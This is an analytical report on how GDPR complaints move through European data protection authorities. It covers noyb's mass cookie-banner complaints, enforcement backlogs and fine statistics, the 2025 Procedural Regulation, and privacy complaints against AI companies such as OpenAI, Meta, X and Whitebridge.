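Companies fixed 42% of all the breaches, 1,028 in total, before any authority acted. The rate was highest for pre-ticked boxes, which 68% of the companies using them removed. The Court of Justice had already ruled in 2019 that such boxes do not produce valid consent, so the high rate suggests that warnings work best where the law is clearest. However, noyb measured the results itself and had no comparison group. The French authority was also preparing to enforce its own rules on cookie banners at the time, so some sites would probably have changed anyway.

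The warnings worked less well on companies with more to lose. Amazon, Google, Facebook and Twitter used custom banners, which noyb checked by hand, and none of them agreed to settle. Of the scanned sites, 82% still broke at least one rule. On 10 August 2021 noyb filed 422 complaints with ten authorities and announced 36 more against large sites with custom banners. About half of the 422 went through the small Austrian authority, partly because noyb could not write to every authority in its own language.

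noyb sent another 270 draft complaints in March 2022, according to IAPP's *NGO serves latest round of cookie complaints* (2022). Techzine's *EU privacy advocate goes after non-compliant cookie banners on websites* reports a later round of 226 formal complaints to 18 authorities. Together the two filing rounds come to 648 complaints, far below the 10,000 websites that noyb had hoped to cover within a year, even allowing for companies that complied after a warning.

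Automation removed most obstacles that stop individuals from complaining. Software detected the breach, lawyers identified who was responsible, and noyb did the paperwork. But Austrian and Belgian law still required a data subject, and noyb recruited some complainants from its own trainees and staff. It asked them to visit the websites, so that the necessary evidence was recorded, and to sign mandates.

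### The dispute over manufactured complaints

In Belgium, companies argued that noyb was really complaining on its own behalf and that the people it represented were a formality. The Belgian data protection authority dismissed two noyb complaints on this ground in 2024. It accepted others against the newspaper publisher Mediahuis because the complainant said he had started that project himself. Mediahuis appealed, and in March 2025 the Market Court in Brussels annulled the authority's order, finding that noyb had abused the right to complain. Three months later the authority dismissed 16 more complaints.

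One of the remaining cases concerned the Flemish public broadcaster VRT. According to the Belgian DPA's *Draft Decision of 18 September 2025* (2025), noyb recorded its technical findings on 17 May 2021 and sent VRT a warning on 30 May. The complainant, a trainee at noyb, did not sign a mandate until 2 August, and noyb filed the complaint eight days later.

EU law denies a right to anyone who abuses it, and the Court of Justice has a two-part test for abuse. First, objective circumstances must show that the person met the formal conditions of a rule but defeated its purpose. Second, the person must have intended to gain an advantage by creating those conditions artificially.

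The Belgian authority considered both parts met. It argued that a mandate should be initiated by the affected person, whereas noyb had chosen the targets and then looked for someone to represent. It added that a trainee might find it hard to refuse, and that the wishes of noyb's board or donors might take precedence over the trainee's interests. Its main argument was that noyb was giving itself a power that the Belgian and Austrian legislatures had withheld, because neither country had adopted Article 80(2), the EU's provision for complaints led by organisations. The authority accepted that organisations may help people to complain, but objected to "designing complaints for complainants who do not exist at that time". It pointed out that Europe's data protection authorities receive more than 100,000 complaints a year and employ just under 4,000 people.

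When the Belgian data protection authority dismissed NOYB's 16 complaints, it also supported changing the law so that organisations could complain in their own name, according to CADE's *Belgium's data Protection Authority Dismisses Complaints Filed by NOYB*.

Because noyb had filed the VRT complaint in Austria, the Austrian authority could object to the dismissal, and it did. It argued that a complainant must supply screenshots and log files from the moment of the visit, so someone has to prepare before the complainant opens the page. Where national law does not allow complaints without a mandate, it added, an organisation has little choice but to look for breaches first and file complaints afterwards. It also considered the trainee's motive irrelevant, since the website had allegedly processed his data without valid consent.

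The case therefore went to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB (2026) sided with Austria in Binding Decision 1/2026, which it adopted in May and published in July 2026. It warned that a broad concept of abuse could restrict the fundamental right to data protection, so authorities must interpret abuse strictly. The purpose of Articles 77 and 80(1) is to let a person complain about the use of her data and have a qualified organisation represent her. The Board accepted that noyb had played a leading role and had used automated tools and preset criteria, but found that the complaint still fulfilled that purpose.

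On intention, the Board held that an authority should not separate a representative's aims from those of the person it represents. The authority also bears the burden of proof, and the Belgian authority had no concrete evidence that donors or noyb's board had put their own interests first. The complaint sought to end an alleged breach, and nobody had shown that noyb or the trainee wanted compensation or any other financial benefit. The Court of Justice had applied similar reasoning in *Brillen Rottler* in March 2026, when it held that even a formally correct access request can be abusive if the person makes it in order to create a claim for damages.

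The Board's reasoning is persuasive on the trainee's right to complain, because he did visit the site and even the Belgian authority accepted that he might have suffered a real breach. Its reasoning on Article 80(2) is weaker, because the Board did not directly answer the argument about the power the two legislatures had withheld. If an organisation can recruit a complainant from its own staff, a country's decision not to adopt Article 80(2) makes little difference for any website its staff can visit.

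Businesses disliked the result. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald warned in *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* that any activist group could now copy noyb's method on a large scale. So far, there is limited evidence to support that fear. The method has existed since 2021, and according to the Austrian authority, no authority outside Belgium had treated the coordinated cookie complaints as abusive. Yet noyb filed only 21 complaints of any kind in 2025. A group with more money, or more willingness to bring weak cases, might file more.

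Clifford Chance raised a more serious concern after the Belgian dismissals, arguing that authorities with scarce staff should prioritise substantial harm over technical breaches that do not trouble the people concerned. Mass complaints take up time that an authority could spend on someone who has lost a job or a loan. But if authorities acted only on grievances that individuals felt strongly enough to raise, they would rarely deal with harm that is small for each person but large in total.

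The ruling is narrower than the warnings about a flood of complaints suggest. The Board decided on the evidence in one file and reserved the right to reach a different conclusion in another, even between the same parties. Authorities must still check that a mandate is valid, which nobody had disputed in the trainee's case. A group that sought money might fare worse. The Board did not decide whether VRT's banner was lawful. According to the Belgian DPA (2026), it formally agreed in July to examine that question, almost five years after noyb had filed the complaint. No one had appealed against the 16 earlier dismissals, and the Board's decision did not reopen them.

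The method also has a practical limit. A trainee can become a data subject by opening a public website, but to complain about a hiring tool or a welfare system, noyb would usually need someone who had actually applied for the job or benefit.

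## How GDPR complaints reach an authority and why many stall

Suppose noyb finds such an applicant in Vienna, and the recruitment platform that rejected her has its main EU office in Dublin. She can complain to the Austrian data protection authority, but it will not normally decide her case. It passes the complaint to the lead authority, Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Lawyers call this the one-stop shop because it spares a company from dealing with 27 authorities at once. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 67% of the cross-border complaints it has handled as lead authority since 2018 came through an authority in another country.

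### From Vienna to Dublin and back

The Austrian authority checks that the complaint is complete and works out which authority should lead. This can take some effort because a company does not always make decisions about data at its largest office. Between May 2018 and November 2023, authorities opened 3,813 procedures to identify the lead authority and the others concerned (EDPB, 2023). If a case affects only people in Austria, the lead authority can leave it to the Austrian one, but authorities had started that procedure only 107 times by then.

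Once the Irish authority takes the case, it questions the company and may try to settle the complaint. If that fails, it investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. The Irish authority can revise the draft to meet their objections or refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, which has one month to make a binding decision, or two if the case is complex. The Irish authority then issues the final decision if it goes against the company. If the complaint is rejected, the Austrian authority issues the decision instead, so that the complainant can challenge it in an Austrian court.

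The GDPR requires the lead authority to submit its draft decision "without delay" but sets no fixed deadline, and most of the delay in cases occurs before the draft is submitted. Disputes between authorities are rare. By November 2023 lead authorities had sent out 1,436 drafts, of which 990 had become final decisions, while the Board had adopted only 11 binding decisions by the end of that year. An ordinary dispute took the Board's staff about three months on average. They spent half of that time checking the file, and in all 11 cases they had to ask for missing information or documents.

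Some cases, such as one against Meta, last far longer than three months at the Board can explain. In 2018 a user asked Meta for data from its internal databases that its download tools did not provide. Meta refused, and the user complained. The Irish authority issued a preliminary draft of its decision in October 2025, seven years after the request.

Other authorities have few ways to speed up a lead authority. They can send a formal request for assistance, which the lead authority must answer within a month. By November 2023 they had sent only 971 of these, compared with more than 12,000 informal requests, which have no deadline. In an emergency, an authority can take temporary measures in its own country and ask the Board for an urgent decision. The Board had made two such decisions by the end of 2023.

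A complainant can sue an authority that fails to act, if she has the money and patience. According to noyb's *5 Years of the GDPR* (2023), Max Schrems had to bring three sets of litigation against the Irish authority, at an estimated cost of more than €10 million, before his complaint about Facebook's data transfers led to a €1.2 billion fine. A complainant may also struggle to find out what is happening in her case. noyb reported that the French and Swedish authorities did not treat complainants as parties to their cases, and that the Polish authority made them travel to Warsaw to photograph their files.

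### How many complaints stall

Average closure times make the system look quicker than it is because they leave out every complaint that is still waiting. According to the EDPB, complaints that authorities had closed by late 2023 took an average of two months from receipt to closure in Spain, five and a half in Ireland and 18 in Romania. These averages also combine disputes with a local shop and disputes with a global platform.

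noyb's own cases look far worse. In May 2023 authorities had not decided 85.9% of the more than 800 cases it had filed, and 58% had waited over 18 months. Only 3.9% had ended with an authority ruling on the law. noyb deliberately picks large companies and disputed legal questions, so its cases are not typical. They are closer, though, to the kind of case that someone would bring against a major AI developer.

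TheStory.ie's *Data Protection Commission says 111 complaints that are at least five years* (2026), based on a freedom of information request, lists the Irish authority's unresolved complaints: 111 that are at least five years old, 102 from 2021, 155 from 2022 and 248 from 2023. Together these make up less than 3% of the roughly 23,200 complaints the authority received from May 2018 to the end of 2023, so most people get some kind of outcome.

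Cross-border complaints are more likely to remain open. By the end of 2025, the Irish authority had concluded 79% of those it led, which left about 400 open. It concluded 208 that year, 43% more than in 2024, but received 315, so the backlog grew by about 100.

The pace of final decisions has picked up across the EU. The EDPB (2026) counted 572 final one-stop-shop decisions in 2025, more than half as many as in the first five and a half years. That total includes cases in which the lead authority only recorded a settlement, so it is better evidence of faster closure than of tougher enforcement.

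### The Irish record

The best-known criticism of the Irish authority comes from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group. According to ICCL's *5 years* (2023), the Board had overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions in EU-wide investigations, each time to demand tougher action. It had overruled only one other country, once. ICCL also found that Ireland ended 83% of cross-border complaints by amicable resolution, a settlement in which the company usually does what the complainant asked and the authority makes no finding against it.

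The 75% figure is based on only eight decisions, because ICCL left out settlements. Ireland also handles the largest companies and some of the hardest legal questions, so other authorities had more reason to examine its drafts closely. Even so, six reversals out of eight, all in the same direction, are hard to attribute to chance. The Irish authority had already investigated these cases, so a staff shortage would not explain why it proposed milder outcomes than its peers wanted.

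A settlement can satisfy the person who complained without changing the practice they complained about. For example, a platform could ignore requests for data until someone complains, then hand over only that person's data. Eight companies, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, accounted for 87% of cross-border complaints to Ireland. ICCL pointed out that the Board's guidelines advise against settling with repeat offenders or in matters likely to affect many people.

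The Irish authority argues that settlements are often the best outcome for the individual, at least where nobody is at risk or where the two sides have misunderstood each other. It says that most complaints about access to data grow out of something else, such as a falling-out with an employer, a dispute over money or poor customer service. The GDPR also requires an authority to investigate a complaint only "to the extent appropriate". These are good reasons not to spend a year on a minor, isolated complaint, but they are weaker when many people complain about the same platform, because the pattern then matters more than any single request.

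Settlements remain the usual outcome. In 2025 Ireland notified other authorities of 163 amicable resolutions, equal to 78% of the cross-border complaints it concluded, and rejected or dismissed 34 cases. It issued only seven final decisions in cross-border cases. Four ended in a reprimand, one of which came with an order to change practices, and two found no breach.

The seventh was the €530 million fine for TikTok for transferring user data to China. No authority's objection sent the case to the Board, which suggests that Ireland and its peers now agree more often on large cases, though one case is not enough to establish this.

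Ireland's data protection authority has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, well over half of DLA Piper's total for all countries. A large part of that sum comes from noyb's two largest cases against Meta, which went through the Board before Ireland imposed the fines. An Irish court must confirm every fine before the authority can collect it, and companies often appeal. The authority collected €125,000 in 2025, all from a Dublin education board.

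### What the fine rate measures

noyb has tried to compare all the authorities with a single number, the share of cases that end in a fine. Between 2018 and 2023 the average was 1.3%. The table below sets noyb's highest and lowest rates beside the change in each authority's budget, as reported by the EDPB.

| Authority | Cases ending in a fine, 2018–2023 | Change in budget, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
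| Slovakia | 6.84% | +6% |
| Bulgaria | 4.19% | +100% |
| Cyprus | 3.12% | +130% |
| Greece | 2.65% | −15% |
| Croatia | 2.54% | +33% |
| Ireland | 0.26% | +64% |
| Sweden | 0.25% | +58% |
| Finland | 0.21% | +31% |
| Poland | 0.18% | +84% |
| France | 0.10% | +39% |
| Netherlands | 0.03% | +62% |

Ireland and France rank near the bottom by fine rate, yet they have imposed some of the largest fines in Europe. The rate gives a €500 fine for a shop's security camera the same weight as Ireland's €1.2 billion fine for Meta. It also depends on how an authority registers mass complaints. France's rate would have been lower if its authority had registered a separate complaint for each of the roughly 10,000 people behind La Quadrature du Net's complaint about Google.

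Authorities disagree on what counts as a case. The Irish authority logged 16,160 new cases in 2025, but only 3,385 of them went on to its complaint-handling process. Dividing its fines by the smaller number would make its fine rate almost five times higher. The Board has started a project to make these statistics comparable. In Denmark only the courts can impose GDPR fines, and Slovenia lacked the legislation to impose them until 2023, so a low fine rate in either country would be weak evidence of how its authority performs.

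noyb contrasts the 378 fines that Spain's authority issued in 2022, against 15,128 complaints, with the 3.7 million speeding tickets issued in the country that year. The comparison is weaker than it sounds. A speed camera produces its own evidence, and nobody counts the speeding drivers who got away. Some complaints also turn out to be unfounded or have nothing to do with data protection. noyb's better point is that ignored access requests and unlawful cookie banners are simple enough for an authority to handle in a standard way, with a standard fine.

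Authorities also have tools other than fines, such as ordering a company to change its practices, delete data or stop processing it. The Irish authority reprimanded the country's prison service for using security cameras to monitor an employee's movements in a disciplinary case. After a television programme reported in September 2025 that a company was selling precise location data from Irish phones, the authority traced the company and got it to suspend its use of Irish users' location data. Neither case would raise Ireland's fine rate, although the suspension may have protected more people than many fines do.

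Counting all formal measures gives a fairer picture than counting fines alone. In 2022 Spain used its corrective powers in 774 decisions, about twice the number of its fines, while France used them in 178 and the Netherlands in only 17. Yet the Dutch authority had received 4,723 complaints in 2020, according to the EDPB's *Overview on resources made available by Member States* (2021). A preference for orders and reprimands therefore can't explain its low fine rate. It may have settled many complaints informally, which these figures leave out.

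Fines probably matter most to companies that are not party to the case, whereas a private settlement can hardly deter a competitor that never hears of it. In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said that a decision with a fine against their own company would push its managers towards compliance, and 61.5% said that fines against other organisations would influence their company too. The survey measured opinions, not what companies did.

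### Money or will

The authorities blame a lack of money and staff. In 2021, 82% of them told the Board that their budgets were insufficient and 86% that they had too few staff. By late 2023 the vast majority still said so, and 57% considered themselves poorly equipped for cross-border cooperation. The Dutch authority admitted in 2021 that a lack of resources had prevented it from handling all of its resolved complaints within a reasonable time or to a satisfactory standard.

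ICCL and noyb doubt that a lack of money is the main cause. ICCL noted that the authorities' combined budgets had doubled between 2016 and 2022, to about €338 million. noyb blames a lack of political will to stand up to technology giants. Its preferred example is the Netherlands, where the budget rose by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines.

The table partly supports noyb. Budgets grew by an average of 51% at the five authorities with the highest fine rates and by 56% at the six with the lowest. Slovakia's barely grew and Greece's shrank. But this is weak evidence against the authorities' explanation, because the table shows how fast budgets grew, not whether they were large enough. Governments also gave many authorities new tasks in those years, including work under other EU digital laws. And an authority that spends new money on handling more complaints will not necessarily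 have a higher fine rate.

Ireland is a clearer case because its authority has grown so much. The authority's budget rose from €16.9 million in 2020 to €29.1 million in 2025, and its staff rose from 145 to 295. It is concluding more complaints, as one would expect if a lack of capacity had been part of the problem, but the share it settles has hardly changed since ICCL's report.

New cases may also take up the new staff's time. The 16,160 cases in 2025 were 45% more than the year before. The authority says that many people used AI to write their submissions, which made the files longer and more complicated, and that AI-generated complaints are often inaccurate or invalid. By June 2026 it was well on the way to 20,000 cases for the year, according to the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026). AI thus makes complaining easier without making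 investigations easier to the same degree. If that continues, better access to the complaint system could mean longer waits for everyone who uses it.

The budget of Austria's data protection authority roughly doubled between 2020 and 2024, and its staff grew from 43 to 60. noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* (2025) nevertheless reports that the authority routinely misses its six-month legal deadline, and that it is not unusual for a decision on a cookie banner to take three years. In 2023 the authority conducted 4,030 proceedings and imposed 55 fines.

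The authority tried to limit its workload by accepting no more than two complaints a month from any one person. In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the authority could refuse abusive complaints but could not set such a limit. noyb says that the authority also reduces its caseload in other ways. It often warns complainants that it will close the file unless they object within two weeks to the company's latest statement, and it drops cases when a company complies at the last minute, sometimes after years of dispute.

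An authority also has incentives to avoid hard cases. Fining a large company takes years and usually leads to an appeal, which takes up more staff time, while a settlement closes the case quickly and without an appeal. noyb argues that enforcement would pay for itself, since a single fine for Google could in theory reach €6 billion. But in Ireland fines go to the state, so the authority's budget stays the same whether it wins or loses.

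Lack of money therefore explains slow handling better than it explains mild outcomes. More staff can shorten the wait for an answer to a simple complaint, but they will not by themselves make an authority choose a two-year investigation over a settlement or propose a heavier penalty after investigating. The Board's power to overrule a lead authority has had a more visible effect on outcomes than any budget increase. In an ordinary dispute, however, the Board can use that power only after the lead authority has produced a draft decision.

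### The new Procedural Regulation

The EU has set deadlines for that draft. Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 appeared in the Official Journal on 12 December 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement*. It applies from 2 April 2027, according to MLex's *Rules to speed up cross-border enforcement of EU's GDPR data law* (2025). The new deadlines in the table come from the text Parliament and Council had agreed, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2025).

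| Step in a cross-border case | Under the GDPR alone | From April 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Local authority forwards the complaint | No fixed deadline | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority confirms that it is responsible | No fixed deadline | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority submits a draft decision | "Without delay" | 12 months in simple cases, 15 in others, plus up to 12 more in complex ones |
| Other authorities object | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
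| Lead authority revises the draft or goes to the Board | No fixed deadline | 3 months |
| Board decides | 1 month, or 2 if complex | The same, after up to 4 weeks to check the objections |

A complex, disputed case would take a little over three years if every authority used all the time it had. That is slow for a rejected job applicant, but faster than the VRT cookie complaint, where it took almost five years just to establish that noyb was allowed to bring it.

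A lead authority that misses a deadline faces no penalty, and its late draft remains valid. However, courts must take missed deadlines into account when deciding whether an authority has failed to handle a complaint, which should make such lawsuits easier to win. If the lead authority extends its deadline, another authority can also declare that people's rights need urgent protection. If the extended deadline then passes without a draft, the authority that made the declaration can take temporary measures in its own country without proving the urgency.

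The Regulation also brings some disagreements between authorities forward. Within three months of accepting an ordinary case, the lead authority must send the others a summary of the facts, the legal issues and the proposed scope of the investigation. If they can't agree on the scope of a complaint-based case, the lead authority must ask the Board for an urgent decision. A lead authority could otherwise investigate a narrow question, such as whether a company's privacy notice was clear, and ignore the more important question of whether the company was allowed to use the data at all.

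Complainants gain rights that until now have varied by country. The local authority must accept a complaint that contains a short list of required information, subject to national formalities such as language. The lead authority cannot then reconsider whether it is admissible. A complainant can deal with her local authority throughout. She can comment on the preliminary findings, and on the reasons for a planned rejection before the lead authority submits its draft decision. Every complaint must end in a decision that she can challenge in court. She also remains a complainant if the authority handles her complaint within its own investigation, which could help in cases like noyb's complaint about Whitebridge in Lithuania.

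The Regulation creates a shortcut called early resolution for complaints about individual rights, such as access or erasure. Suppose the applicant in Vienna asked the recruitment platform for her data and got no answer. She complains, and the platform then sends the data. The authority can tell her that her complaint no longer has a purpose. If she does not object within four weeks, the authority closes the case.

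This should clear many simple complaints quickly, and her right to object partly protects her from a settlement she doesn't want. But it also risks entrenching the habit ICCL criticised in Ireland, because a company can ignore requests and comply only for people who complain. The lead authority may still investigate the wider practice after closing a complaint, but it doesn't have to, and the other authorities cannot formally object to the closure. This limitation is serious for AI, because the applicant would have her data but nobody would have examined whether the platform's software treated other applicants unfairly.

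Digital rights groups had wanted more from the common procedural rules. In 2023 noyb welcomed the idea but warned that the rules would have to be comprehensive to work. The network EDRi argued in *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025) that the final text might entrench old problems and create new ones.

The Regulation's text gives some grounds for that concern. It sets up three procedures, for early resolution, simple cases and ordinary cases, each with its own conditions and deadlines. In an ordinary case, the authorities must exchange a summary, comments and replies before the lead authority can write its preliminary findings. This adds steps to the stage where cases already lose the most time. National law still governs whatever the Regulation leaves out, including time limits for complaining and how complainants must identify themselves. A complainant's lawyer will therefore have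 to know the GDPR, the new Regulation and the procedural law of two countries.

The extra steps may save time later if they prevent disputes at the Board, but few complainants will benefit, since the Board had adopted only 11 binding decisions in five and a half years. The fixed deadlines should help more of them, especially those whose files would otherwise sit untouched for years. They will not help anyone who is already waiting, because the deadlines for decisions cover only complaints lodged after the Regulation starts to apply. If someone complains about an AI company in March 2027, the lead authority will have no fixed deadline for producing a draft decision.

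## Complaints about AI under data protection and platform law

The first complaints about generative AI reached European authorities in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's launch. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained to the Polish authority about biographical details ChatGPT had invented, and the French authority received at least five complaints. By March 2026 neither authority had published a final decision, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Later complaints have helped change how some companies train their models, but the main legal questions are still open.

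### False statements by ChatGPT

In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. He had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. OpenAI replied that it could not correct it and could only block it in answers to certain prompts, which would leave the false information in the system. According to noyb, a company unable to correct its data violates the GDPR, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate.

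The complaint took almost nine months to reach the unit that would handle it. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, records that the Austrian authority first tried to broker a settlement and warned that it would otherwise send the file to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main EU office. noyb asked the authority not to apply this "one-stop shop" rule. In June OpenAI answered the complainant's request for his data, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. The Austrian authority decided in September that it was not solely responsible for the case, and in January 2025 the Irish authority passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit. In autumn 2026, noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of the group's AI cases, still listed the complaint as pending.

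noyb's second complaint concerns a much more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It generated a story in which he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story also contained his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children, which made it more believable. "Some think that there is no smoke without fire," he said in BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

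noyb filed the complaint in Norway on 20 March 2025. By the end of June Ireland had taken over as lead authority, and in November 2026 noyb still listed the case as pending. It wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the story and adjust the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results about people.

noyb's *Complaint* (2025) relies on the same accuracy rule as the case about the date of birth. In law, then, a wrong birthday and an invented double murder breach the same principle, although an authority could treat the murder story as a reason for a heavier penalty. A defamation suit would address the damage to Holmen's name more directly, but he would have to bring it himself and risk the costs, whereas a complaint is free.

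The case is also harder to prove than noyb's cookie complaints. Anyone could open a website and see its banner, but a chatbot may never give the same answer twice. The technology site The Decoder could not reproduce the story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots (*ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions*). noyb says the answer could be reconstructed in other accounts, but it published only a screenshot, not the full conversation, so outsiders can't rule out that Holmen's earlier prompts influenced the result. The Irish authority can ask both sides for the whole conversation. Anyone else in Holmen's position would benefit from saving theirs in full.

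### Training on users' posts

The complaints about AI training involve far more people. In March 2024 Meta told the Irish authority that it planned to train its language model on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU. It relied on "legitimate interest" rather than consent. This legal ground lets a company use personal data unless people's rights outweigh its reasons, and it gives users a right to object. On 6 June noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, arguing that Meta needed each user's permission. Within two weeks Meta announced that it would pause the plan.

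noyb credits its complaints with the pause. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) instead describes it as the result of the authority's own talks with the company. Those talks had begun in March without stopping the plan, and the pause came within days of the complaints, so the complaints probably at least hastened it.

The pause made the complaints harder to pursue. noyb had asked several authorities to start an urgency procedure instead of waiting for Ireland. The Austrian authority refused in August 2024. According to noyb's *C081-06 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, it said that individuals have no right to demand such a procedure and that Meta had already stopped. It then forwarded the complaint to the Irish authority.

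Ireland's Data Protection Commission took the general question to the European Data Protection Board. The regulator's *Request for an Opinion of the European Data Protection Board* (2024) mentioned the complaints it had received about AI models, so those complaints helped put the subject on the Board's agenda. The Board's opinion of December 2024 set out criteria for judging AI training but did not judge Meta's plan. Meta revised the plan, gave users clearer notices and a simpler objection form, and added measures to remove identifying details from the training data. It started training on 27 May 2025.

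Ireland's Data Protection Commission did not object to the training, but it states in its annual report that it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of the data. It also told Meta to report on how well the safeguards work. In May 2025 the Commission expected that report in October, but in its annual report for 2025 it still described Meta's report as due once the company had completed a training run with European data.

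noyb's complaints have mostly gone badly since then. Ireland decided the one that noyb had filed there on 16 March 2026, and noyb marks it as lost. Its list shows six of the 11 complaints as lost and five as pending. Even so, noyb's annual report, published in August 2026, still describes the legality of the training as a question that authorities have not clarified.

Users therefore got a better way to object, but they did not get the right to be asked first. This matters in practice because only people who know about the training can object. In a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany commissioned by noyb, about a quarter had not heard of the plan, and only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for it. According to noyb, Meta also accepts objections only if users make them before the training starts. A late ruling could do little for people who missed that deadline, since Meta has released some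 of its models for anyone to download and cannot recall them. noyb has sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter and is considering a collective action.

LinkedIn went through a similar process, apparently without a complaint. It told the Irish authority about its training plans in March 2025, agreed to use less data and to filter out trade union content, and strengthened its measures to exclude users under 18. The authority saw no need for further action before training began in November. Regulators can therefore win such safeguards without a complaint. Complaints mattered more to the dispute over consent, which the authority's talks with the companies did not resolve.

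In August 2024, before noyb had complained about X, the Irish authority asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts. Cross-Border Data Forum calls this the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI. X agreed to suspend the training. The following week, noyb complained to nine authorities to increase the pressure on Ireland (Reuters, *X hit with Austrian data use complaint over AI training*, 2024).

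noyb considered the Irish action too narrow. Max Schrems said that the authority had acted "around the edges" and had not questioned whether the training was legal, according to The Star's *Elon Musk’s X faces privacy complaints in Europe over data use* (2024). noyb also asked what would happen to the data that X had already used. The court case ended in September 2024 with a permanent commitment by X and no ruling.

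Seven months later, in April 2025, the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened its own inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok. The Decoder's *Irish data protection authority investigates Grok again* suggests that Elon Musk's AI company xAI may have prompted the inquiry by buying X. noyb's list shows eight complaints about the training, all still pending after more than two years.

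In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to let AI companies rely on legitimate interest for training. The proposal is separate from the AI Omnibus, which changed the AI Act's timetable, and noyb is campaigning against it. If Parliament and the Council adopt it, the central argument of the Meta and X complaints will be much weaker for future training.

### Clearview and Whitebridge

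Complainants can win and still see fines go unpaid. According to noyb, Clearview has neither paid nor appealed roughly €100 million in fines, and it now claims to have collected more than 60 billion photos.

noyb's criminal complaint of October 2025 tries to reach the people who run the company. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and Austria has done so for certain breaches. Prosecutors can proceed against managers personally, who could face prison, as The Star reported. Authorities have found no way to collect a fine from a company with no office in the EU, but its executives may want to travel there.

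Whitebridge AI is based in Lithuania, so the authority there does not have that problem. The company compiles reports on people from social media and other online sources, adds AI-generated descriptions of their personalities, and sells the reports to anyone. It had produced about 560,000 reports by August 2025, according to PPC Land's *Privacy group files complaint against AI surveillance service*. Its advertising encourages people to pay to see what it holds about them, although the GDPR entitles them to a free copy.

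Two people asked Whitebridge for a free copy of their data and received nothing, so noyb bought the reports about them. According to noyb's *Whitebridge.ai* (2025), the reports contained false warnings of "sexual nudity" and "dangerous political content". When the two asked for corrections, Whitebridge demanded a qualified electronic signature, a strictly regulated kind of digital signature that EU law does not require for such requests.

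noyb complained on 29 September 2025. By 23 October the Lithuanian authority had begun an inquiry, as LRT (2025), the country's public broadcaster, reported. Lithuanian law does not allow the authority to examine a complaint on a matter that it is already inspecting, which is why it dropped noyb's. The inspection can cover everyone in Whitebridge's reports instead of two complainants. In return, the two have lost their own case for now. The authority has promised to tell noyb the outcome, and noyb can then appeal.

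### Italy's own cases against Replika and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first in Europe to act against AI companies, and it did so on its own initiative. In February 2023 it ordered the American company Luka to stop processing Italian users' data through Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. It was worried about children and emotionally vulnerable adults, and the app had no proper age check. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million.

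The Garante's case against OpenAI began with a fault on 20 March 2023 that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew the chatbot from Italy. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, given people a way to keep their data out of training and introduced an age check. The Garante then suspended the ban.

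The Garante did not fine OpenAI until November 2024, when it set the penalty at €15 million. It had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also found that OpenAI had informed people poorly, failed to report the March 2023 fault properly and lacked an age check at launch. The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026.

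The court ruled only on jurisdiction, not on whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act against it. In February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had brought formal charges, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its main EU establishment. The court held that the Irish authority had jurisdiction over any case without a final decision by that date.

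The Garante had argued that the one-stop shop covers only continuing breaches, not those a company had committed before it opened an EU office. The court rejected this because a judge would then have to examine the merits of a case to decide who could investigate it. That is a sensible way to avoid confusion, but it also lets a company that one authority is investigating move the case to another country by setting up its main EU office there before the decision. The court did not find that OpenAI had done this on purpose.

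Other national authorities had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland. Shortly after the Italian fine, an official at one authority announced that its decision on OpenAI was ready and about to appear, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. The decision had not appeared by March 2026. The annulled fine had been the only final decision in Europe about the launch of generative AI. Canadian regulators ruled on the merits first, finding in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start.

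Opening a case without a complaint helped the Garante act quickly, but the case was still subject to the jurisdictional rules that slow complaints down. The emergency ban lasted only weeks, yet it changed ChatGPT more than the fine did.

### Scam advertisements and the Digital Services Act

Fraudsters use pictures of famous people to advertise fake investments, and AI tools now make it easy to imitate a face or a voice. Under the GDPR, the famous person can complain about the misuse of her image, but someone who loses money to the advertisement usually cannot complain about that loss, because it did not result from unlawful use of his own data.

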